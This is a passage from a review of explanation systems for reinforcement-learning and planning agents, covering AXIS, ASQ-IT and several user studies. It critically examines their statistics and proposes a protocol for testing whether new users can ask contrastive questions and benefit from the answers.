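After each simulation, the model drafts an explanation and decides what to try next. It can continue for up to ten rounds, but most of the models usually stopped sooner. This system, too, accepts free text but relies on a restricted language internally. Its manoeuvres have names such as "change lane" and "give way", because long lists of steering and acceleration values are hard for a language model to interpret. In a small analysis of three scenarios, these names improved the explanations of both models tested.

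In one scenario, another car cuts in front of the user's car and slows down, and the user's car moves to the left lane. When asked why, one model simulated the scene without the other car's manoeuvre, then without that car at all. The user's car stayed in its lane both times, so the model concluded that the user's car had changed lanes to avoid the other one. This is good evidence about the cause, but a user who had expected the car to brake would still not know why changing lanes was better than braking. The model could have tested that with WHATIF, but the user would need to tell it which alternative they had in mind.

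Gyevnár and colleagues evaluated AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios and 22 questions, all prepared in advance. Another language model scored the results. With all five models, AXIS's explanations scored higher for correctness than explanations written without the simulator. The best average was 4.23 out of 5 with AXIS and 3.73 without the simulator, but these two scores come from different models.

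However, the comparison favours AXIS because its score for each question comes from the round with the best-rated explanation, while the baseline had only one attempt. Picking the highest of several ratings raises the average even if the simulations don't improve the explanations.

The scoring model also predicted the vehicle's destination and next action after reading an explanation. These predictions played no part in choosing the best round, so they are a fairer test. With GPT-4.1, the number of correct destinations rose from 13 to 16 out of 22. Destination accuracy improved for four of the five language models, but accuracy on the next action improved for only two and fell for the other three. No humans judged the explanations, but the researchers plan to compare the model's scores with human scores.

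### Checking before answering

A system can't rely on users to notice a misunderstanding. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, asked 29 people to mark false information and faulty reasoning in explanations of search-and-rescue agents. Their marks had no significant relationship to the actual errors. Some participants preferred explanations that they knew didn't fit the agent's strategy, because the explanations could have been true of another agent.

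These errors were in answers, not in translated questions, and the participants were university students. But a mistranslation may be even harder to spot, because every sentence in an answer to the wrong question can be true. A system should therefore check its interpretation before answering, and it could do this in several ways for the question about the steady pump.

| Check | What the user might see |
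|---|---|
| Restate the query | "You're asking what would have happened if the pump had stayed at 4 volts for four steps." |
| Show the foil | An animation of the tank with the pump held at 4 volts |
| Ask about the missing part | "Do you mean no change in voltage, or a slower change?" |
| Correct a false assumption | "The pump did stay at 4 volts in the period you selected." |
| Decline the question | "I can't work out the cost of electricity, but I can compare water levels." |

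*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) asks language models to explain which phrase of the English text became which part of the formula. This could reveal a phrase that the model left out, but a model can also explain the user's sentence well and still write a formula that means something else. It is safer to restate the query by applying fixed templates to the translated version, as long as the restatement avoids the user's ambiguous word. If that word is "steady", for example, "You want the pump kept steady" would not help anyone notice that it was misunderstood.

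Users also need a way to correct just the part that is wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues mention nl2spec, a tool that works through the parts of a formula one at a time to deal with ambiguity. According to *LTLGuard*, nl2spec's developers have also tested a version in which users correct the translation. Correcting individual parts seems better than asking people to approve a whole formula, given how often Greenman and colleagues' participants misread formulas.

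**Showing a matching clip.** A clip can reveal mistakes that a formula hides, including those made by experts. Amitai and colleagues translate "the frog crosses the river without turning back" into a formula of this form:

start → (¬down) U end

Taken literally, the arrow means "if... then", so any clip that doesn't begin before the river satisfies the formula, whatever happens in it. A search could therefore return a clip of the frog standing on the road, and anyone who saw it would know something was wrong. The arrow may just be loose notation, since the formulas for the finished menus use "and" instead.

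Some participants in ASQ-IT's usability study said the written instructions were confusing but that they understood the system better once they tried it. This suggests that seeing results helps people learn what a query means, though the study didn't measure how many mistranslations they would catch. A clip also can't settle every ambiguity. A clip of the frog crossing the river quickly and without turning back fits both descriptions, so the user can't tell which one the system searched for.

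**Asking about the missing part.** Language models tend to fill gaps with whatever seems most likely. Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that explored every room before clearing any rubble. Some of its moves would have suited either exploring or rescuing. When GPT-4 had only a description of the task, or the description and examples of the agent's past moves, it assumed the agent was rescuing. It identified the real strategy in none of the 20 explanations checked for each condition. With rules extracted from the agent's behaviour, it identified the strategy 90% of the time. A model that has to guess a missing foil may likewise choose the one most people would mean, even when this user meant something else.

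Asking about every gap would be tedious, so the system could simulate the most plausible translations and ask only if they lead to different answers. The translations in the steady pump example do, so the system should ask. If both foils had done worse than the agent, one answer could have covered both. None of the studies here tests this approach, and it would work only if the language model included the user's meaning among its candidates.

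**Correcting a false assumption.** *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains that a why-question presupposes an event. "Why did the vehicle drive down road A?" assumes that it did. As with the grammar for the small grid, the system can check this assumption before answering, and AXIS's WHAT query provides the information it needs.

Other assumptions are harder to find because they aren't part of the fact or the foil. In one AXIS scenario, a building hides an approaching car. The user's vehicle infers that the car is there and stops, and the question is why it doesn't turn "when there is no vehicle to give way to". A good answer has to point out that there is one. Similarly, "Why not take the shorter route along the bottom?" assumes that the bottom route is shorter. The AXIS evaluation doesn't separately measure how often the system corrects such assumptions,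 so a new test should include questions with deliberate mistakes.

**Declining a question.** Fouilhé and colleagues define their translators to return nothing if no supported question or goal fits. The coordinator in *TalkToAgent* has to report an error if no tool suits the request, and the coder has to reject controllers that are too complex for simple rules. But all 90 questions used to test the coordinator were of supported kinds, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it would recognise an unsupported question.

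Declining out-of-scope questions could matter more than choosing the right tool. Suppose 60 of 100 questions from new users are out of scope, and the system never declines. Even if it chooses the right tool for 97% of the other 40, it will handle about 39 questions properly. In the other 61 or so cases, it will answer a question the user didn't ask.

Near matches are the hardest to judge. In the example about the parent's afternoon, the system treats "Do I have the time to buy shoes" as a question about the existing goal of shopping. This is reasonable if the plan allows enough time for any kind of shopping, but not if it only includes a quick stop for groceries. The system should answer "There is time for the shopping trip in your plan" rather than just "yes", so the parent can see what it checked.

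## Testing whether users can ask and whether the answers help

Amitai and colleagues ran two user studies of ASQ-IT, their menu-based system for finding clips of an agent. In the first, they checked whether laypeople could match queries to behaviour. In the second, they checked whether people with some AI training could use queries to find out what was wrong with an agent. People could do well at one task and badly at the other, so the results should be interpreted separately.

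### Choosing the right query from four

For the first study, Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people on Prolific, with an average age of about 35, and excluded two who finished unusually fast. Training took about ten minutes and covered the driving simulation, the ways a trained agent can go wrong, and the menus. Each part ended with a quiz that participants had to answer correctly to continue. They then explored the system for as long as they liked.

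The test had six questions with four options each. In two, participants watched a clip and chose the query that could have produced it. In another two, they read a description of a behaviour and chose the matching query. In the last two, they read a query and chose the matching description. Participants earned 15 cents for each correct answer.

On four of the six questions, about 90% of participants chose correctly. For the other two, the paper's text says only that participants did significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing. With 38 participants, about 40% correct would be enough to reach significance.

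Two misunderstandings caused about 90% of the wrong answers. Some people confused "behind" with "in front of" because they weren't sure whether the word described the agent or the other car. Others didn't understand the constraint on what happens during the clip, and most of them ignored it. In one question, the start and end of all four queries matched the clip, so anyone who ignored the constraint had to guess.

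The first problem is easy to fix, for example by changing the menu entry to "has a car in front of it". The second is more worrying for contrastive questions. Someone who ignores the constraint in ASQ-IT gets a wide mixture of clips and may notice that something is wrong, but someone who ignores how long a foil lasts gets a single clear answer about a strategy they didn't propose.

Amitai and colleagues conclude that end users can both understand and formulate queries, but the six questions tested only whether people could recognise the right query. To compose a highway query, a user has to set the start position, start lane, end position, end lane and constraint. If users got each of these right 95% of the time, independently, they would get the whole query right only 77% of the time.

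The four options also made the task easier because participants could still use the system during the test. It turns queries into clips, so it couldn't answer the questions directly, but a participant could enter each of the four queries and compare the results, which nobody could do with all 30,000 possible queries.

The researchers also supplied every behaviour in the test. Participants wrote their own queries while exploring, but Amitai and colleagues don't report how many of these matched what the person was looking for. And because ASQ-IT's queries have no foil, we can't tell from the study whether people would state one correctly.

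Participants rated the system significantly above neutral on three of four statements about its effectiveness. The paper calls the fourth result marginally significant, with a p-value of 0.59, which is probably a misprint for 0.059. On statements about efficiency, the typical rating was neutral or slightly below. Many people said the system became easier with use, so a study longer than this half-hour session might find better results.

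### Finding a fault by asking

In the second study, participants had a reason to ask questions. Amitai and colleagues built agents that drove normally until a particular event triggered a second policy. In the main task, the trigger was the agent's car being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. From then on, the agent tried to crash into other cars.

Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning took part. Eight used ASQ-IT. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects varied clips of moments it rates as important. These five could watch up to 40 clips in a fixed order. Each student thought aloud during an interview of about 45 minutes with the paper's first author.

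After a warm-up task, all the students watched two clips of the fault and suggested hypotheses about what might have triggered it. They then used their system to check these hypotheses and gave one final answer. An unrelated answer scored 0, a partly correct one 1 and the exact trigger 3. In the hypothesis task, students could also score 2 by including the exact trigger among several suggestions. The scores below list the students in the same order both times.

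| System | Hypotheses | Mean | Final answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 3 | 1.0 | 3, 1, 3, 1, 1, 0, 3, 3 | 1.88 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 3, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 2.0 | 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 | 1.4 |

Four of the eight ASQ-IT users improved and none got worse. Of the five HIGHLIGHTS users, one improved and three got worse. If we shuffle the 13 score changes randomly between the two groups, a gap this large appears only about 5% of the time.

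However, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users suggested the exact trigger at the start, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. The HIGHLIGHTS group therefore had more room to get worse, and some of the change may just be both groups moving back towards the average. In the final answers alone, four of the eight ASQ-IT users and one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users named the exact trigger. With groups this small, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time.

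The scoring also adds some noise. A final answer could not score 2, so the four students who had scored 2 had to end up with a higher or lower score. This doesn't necessarily lower the average, because a student choosing at random between an exact and a partly correct hypothesis would score 3 or 1 equally often. But three of those four students were in the HIGHLIGHTS group of five, so a couple of lucky or unlucky choices could change that group's mean considerably.

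The unequal start may be luck, or it may come from the warm-up, in which students had to pick a different agent's trigger from a list of four. The HIGHLIGHTS users based their later hypotheses on the kinds of events in that list. Three ASQ-IT users suggested new kinds, such as a change in speed. The real trigger was a lane combined with a position, like the options in the warm-up, so looking beyond the list probably lowered their scores, though someone debugging a real agent would have no such list.

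The way the students used the systems is more convincing than their scores. One ASQ-IT user suspected that the trigger was the combination of being in lane 2 and being above a car. They searched for clips with both conditions and saw the car start to lose control. They then searched for clips where the agent was above a car without specifying a lane, and tested lane 2 on its own, before settling on the combination. Another user wrongly thought at first that the agent was trying to catch up with faster cars, but found the real trigger after nine queries and 72 clips.

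HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't run such tests. One said that even 100 videos wouldn't help, because they needed to refute a hypothesis and kept seeing the same behaviour. Three of the five rejected the correct trigger in favour of a more general, partly correct one. The HIGHLIGHTS users watched an average of 47 clips in this task, compared with 30 for the ASQ-IT users.

This is good, if small-scale, evidence that choosing what to look at helps people test a suspicion about an agent. We can't tell whether laypeople would benefit in the same way. Amitai and colleagues recruited students, partly because online workers try to finish quickly and exploring an agent takes patience. The first author also sat in on every interview. The researchers point out that this applied to both groups, but an interviewer who helped build one of the systems may unintentionally encourage its users more.

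### Answers to questions that researchers chose

Boggess and colleagues tested their explanations of robot teams' plans on 88 people from university mailing lists, with an average age of about 24. Participants saw the team's plan, an alternative plan, and an explanation of why the alternative wouldn't work. They then answered whether a third plan was feasible or said they were not sure. The researchers had picked all the plans in advance.

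One example uses the rescue mission from earlier, with the explanation that the fire comes first and that robot I needs robot III's help. In the third plan, the robots do the tasks in the right order, but robot I tries to rescue the victim alone. Participants who apply the second part of the explanation can see that this plan will fail.

Each participant answered four such questions with these explanations and four with explanations from the baseline, an adaptation of Sreedharan and colleagues' method. On average, they got 3.1 out of 4 right with the new explanations and 0.6 with the baseline. However, the baseline explained only the first failure in each plan. In the example, it would leave out robot I's need for help, and Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that participants couldn't answer correctly without that information.

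Someone guessing "yes" or "no" at random would average 2 out of 4, so the baseline score suggests that people were misled or often chose "not sure". The study shows that people can apply a complete explanation to a new plan. Since there was no group without explanations, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the good explanations helping and how much from the baseline misleading people.

Participants also rated the new explanations higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail and helping them answer. Boggess and colleagues report these four differences as significant, but some of the test statistics look too small for that. For example, the Z value of −1.6 for understanding gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, above their threshold of 0.05.

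Van der Waa and colleagues measured only which explanations people preferred. They showed 82 people pairs of explanations of the agent that has to avoid traps, a forest and a monster, and asked which explanation in each pair helped them more and what had influenced their choices. Participants tended to favour explanations that addressed the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information.

This doesn't show that people want to ask about strategies. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote all the explanations, and the contrastive ones used the agent's second-best action or policy as the foil. They also note that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. In a harder task, people might care more about single actions. The preference for more information also suggests that people don't always want the shortest contrast.

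Some newer studies still give participants little chance to ask questions. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people saw a decision tree and several situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man, and had to work out which action the tree would select. This tests whether people can read the tree. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people work with an agent whose explanations come from templates triggered by particular events, so the designers decide when an explanation appears and what it can contain.

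### Does a contrast make an explanation easier?

People use contrasts naturally, so contrastive explanations might be easier to understand. Narayanan and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict the moves of an agent in a 20 × 20 maze. Participants used either a *complete explanation*, which is a decision tree that gives the agent's action for every situation, or a contrastive one. The contrastive tree gives an action only where the agent differs from "Alice", a player whose simple strategy the participants had memorised. Everywhere else, it is marked "same as Alice".

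The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing to answer the practice questions within two tries. The other 51 used both types of explanation. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large trees had nine or ten.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster predictions | Rated easier | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
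| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Complete explanations were not significantly worse on any measure, even when they were about twice the size of the contrastive ones. The speed difference between two large trees is significant at either reported p-value, 0.0074 in the main text or 0.000074 in the appendix. Only the appendix figure fits the reported t statistic of −4.33, so the main text probably contains a misprint.

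"Never worse" is a fairly weak finding where the contrastive tree was smaller, because participants were more accurate with that tree and 51 people may be too few to detect a real advantage. Narayanan and colleagues also limited the trees to a size that fits on a screen. They expect much larger complete explanations to be very hard to understand, which could favour contrastive ones.

This result may not apply to foils that users choose. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the extra effort of keeping the contrast in mind may explain the result. Someone who read "same as Alice" had to recall Alice's strategy and apply it to the current cell. A user who asks "Why up rather than right?" already has the alternative in mind and only has to make one comparison.

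The task also suited complete explanations, because participants had to predict moves anywhere in the maze, whereas a user with a particular foil usually wants to know about one difference. The "agent" followed randomly generated rules, so its behaviour had no purpose to explain. Both trees described what it did, but neither could include the kind of information that helps in the small grid, namely that the bottom row leads to a dead end.

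On the other hand, a user's own foil may be much vaguer than Alice's strategy. Almost everyone in the experiment could recall her rules, but someone who thinks the frog should have "been more careful" may not know what that would mean at each step. These users could find it even harder to compare the agent with their own foil than with Alice.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports more favourable results for agents with explicitly programmed goals and plans. Its contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones, and their median length did not grow as the full explanations got longer. Participants reported more trust, better understanding and more confidence that the system was correct, though their preferred type of explanation depended on the scenario. The paper recommends letting users state the foil, so that it matches what they expected. It also warns that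 poor or overlong explanations can reduce trust.

Experienced ship's officers were positive too. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a small study in which they supervised a system for avoiding collisions at sea. They found it useful to compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative, and one said that contrastive explanations could reduce reaction times when several ships are involved. They also commented on what the alternative should be like, so the choice of foil seems to matter.

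Researchers could settle the question by using people's own wrong predictions as foils. Participants would watch an agent, predict its next move and say why. Each wrong prediction would be a foil that the participant had believed. The researchers could then randomly show either a contrastive or a complete explanation and test the participant's predictions in new situations.

### Why ratings are not enough

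Asking people whether they understood an explanation is a poor way to find out, but many studies do it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

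| Explanation | Correct | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| The rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map of what influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but they answered correctly about half as often. When they were very confident in an answer based on that sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Similarly, participants in Boggess and colleagues' study didn't rate the baseline explanations as significantly less complete, even though those explanations left out information the participants needed. The researchers point out that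 people can't easily tell when an explanation has left something out.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should test whether explanations change what people can do. They propose several objective measures, listed below with examples of how a researcher might use them after someone has asked a driving agent, "Why did you stay in your lane rather than overtake?"

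| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | "Will the car overtake in this new scene?" | The answer may be easy to guess |
| Identify the goal | "Does this agent care more about speed or about keeping its distance?" | Researchers have to train several agents with different rewards |
| Find a change that alters the action | "Which of these cars would you remove to make it overtake?" | Some explanations give the answer away |
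| Complete a task with the agent | The person drives a second car, and the researchers measure how soon both arrive | A team can do well without an explanation |
| Time taken | How long the person needs to answer | The results are very noisy |

None of these measures directly tests whether someone has learned what their foil would lead to. A sixth measure would be to show them a similar scene with a different gap and ask, "What would happen if the car overtook here?" Someone who has only memorised the original answer would get this wrong when the new gap changes the outcome.

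Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action. Without one, researchers can't tell whether people would have succeeded anyway. Gyevnar and Towers still see a use for ratings, which help show whether people would adopt a system and whether their confidence matches their performance. People who are confident but wrong may be worse off than if they had seen no explanation.

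### A protocol for new users

To find out whether people can ask their own contrastive questions, a designer should measure each point where a question can fail. This proposal combines parts of the studies above.

The designer builds the query language from one set of questions and then freezes it. The test uses questions from new people who haven't seen the language. If the designer adds a predicate after reading the test questions, those questions become part of the design, and the next test needs a new group of people.

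Each test participant watches the agent and says in their own words what they want to ask. Before the participant sees any menus, which could change the question, the researcher records the fact, the foil and how long the foil should last. The participant then enters the question in the system.

| Measure | Counted among | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All questions from new users | Two people independently try to write each question in the language |
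| Correct formulation | Covered questions | Compare the user's query with the recorded question |
| Faithful translation | Correctly formulated questions | Check that the foil the system simulates is the one the user meant |
| Correct answer | Faithfully translated questions | Compare the answer with a trusted simulator or a fault the researchers planted |
| Usefulness | People | Compare performance on an objective task with that of people who got no explanation |

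If a coverage test finds that the language can express 70% of 300 questions, the usual margin of error is about 5 percentage points, assuming the questions are independent. If the questions come from 30 people who ask ten each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between questions from the same person, the margin is about 7 points. Recruiting more people therefore reduces the margin more than collecting extra questions from each one.

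Translating the user's question faithfully is a separate step, even when the user asks it through menus. The system applies its designer's definition of "behind", but the user may have meant "close behind". Researchers can show users the simulated foil and ask whether it is what they meant, but some people will say yes to almost anything. To measure this, researchers should sometimes show a wrong foil on purpose. If users accept 98% of correct foils and 40% of wrong ones, and 85% of the system's foils are correct, users will accept about 89% of the system's foils overall.

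A test of the answers should include cases where the user's foil is better than what the agent did, where the environment doesn't permit the foil, and where the question contains a false assumption. Otherwise, a system that always defends the agent could score well. Planted faults like those in ASQ-IT's second study are useful because the researchers know the right answer.

Researchers should report results for everyone who starts a study. Narayanan and colleagues report excluding 36 of 87 people and warn that their results may not apply to the general population. If 90% of the remaining 51 could use a system, that would be only 53% of the 87 who started. Researchers should also keep people who ask nothing in the data, because a system doesn't help anyone if nobody thinks to question it.

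### What happens to 1,000 questions

Suppose new users bring 1,000 questions, and a test measures the following rates. These invented numbers show how the losses add up.

| Step | Success rate at this step | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| The language can express the question | 0.70 | 700 |
| The user formulates it correctly | 0.85 | 595 |
| The system simulates the intended foil | 0.95 | 565 |
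| The answer is correct | 0.90 | 509 |

The overall rate is 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.51. Although each step succeeds at least 70% of the time, only about half of the questions get a correct answer to what the user meant.

Multiplying the rates works only if each one is measured on the questions that passed the previous steps. For example, *TalkToAgent*'s 96.7% for choosing the intended tool can't be used as the translation rate here.

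The failures also differ in how much harm they do. If the system declines the 300 questions it can't express, those users know they have no answer. The other 191 failures produce a wrong answer or an answer to a different question. These make up 27% of the 700 answers the system gives, and users may not notice any of them. If the system also answers the 300 unsupported questions, almost half of its answers will be wrong or address a different question.

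A designer can use these rates to decide what to improve. Perfect translation would raise the overall rate only from 51% to 54%. Raising coverage from 70% to 85% would bring it to 62% if nothing else changed. But a larger vocabulary means longer menus, and users may make more mistakes with them. If correct formulation fell from 85% to 75%, the overall rate would be 55%. If it fell to 70%, the overall rate would return to 51%.

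Usefulness doesn't belong in the multiplication because it is measured as a difference between groups of people. A correct answer can be useless if the user had already guessed it, and one good answer can help a user more than five other answers.

### Comparing menus with preset questions and free text

The same measures allow a fair comparison between ways of asking. For preset questions, coverage is the share of users' own questions that appear on the list. For free text, correct formulation means that a person could identify the fact and foil from the user's sentence. The rates below are again invented, on the assumption that the free-text system translates questions into the same query language that the menus use.

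| | Preset questions | Menus | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correct formulation | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Faithful translation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Correct answer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Overall | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

In this example, free text doesn't change the overall rate because the language model makes the mistakes that users would have made with menus. Letting users edit the translated question could raise the rate above that of either method.

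Preset questions have the lowest overall rate here, but they could still be the most useful for newcomers who don't know what to ask. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that preset clips may be better when someone only needs a general idea of how an agent behaves. They imagine users starting with HIGHLIGHTS and moving on to ASQ-IT when they want to examine something specific.

Fouilhé and colleagues' study of automated planning is a useful model for such a comparison. They randomly assigned participants to use question templates or to converse with a language model, and analysed 65 people in the first group and 66 in the second. Everyone practised for up to ten minutes on a simple version of the afternoon-planning problem before trying a harder one. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 depending on how good their plan was, which gave them a reason to ask useful questions. However, the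 researchers excluded anyone who never used the explanations, and a study of whether people can ask should include them.

If people who choose their own questions do better than people given preset ones, this could be because choosing helps or because they happened to see better answers. Researchers can separate the two explanations by pairing each person who asks questions with a partner who sees the same questions and answers without having chosen them. If both do equally well on the final task, the benefit comes from the content rather than the choice, so a designer could collect the best questions from early users and offer them to everyone.

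Such a study needs far more participants than ASQ-IT's 13. Researchers need about 93 people in each of two independent groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in a task's pass rate from 50% to 70%. The first four measures don't require a comparison group, so a team with a small budget can start with 30 new users and find out at which step most of their questions fail.
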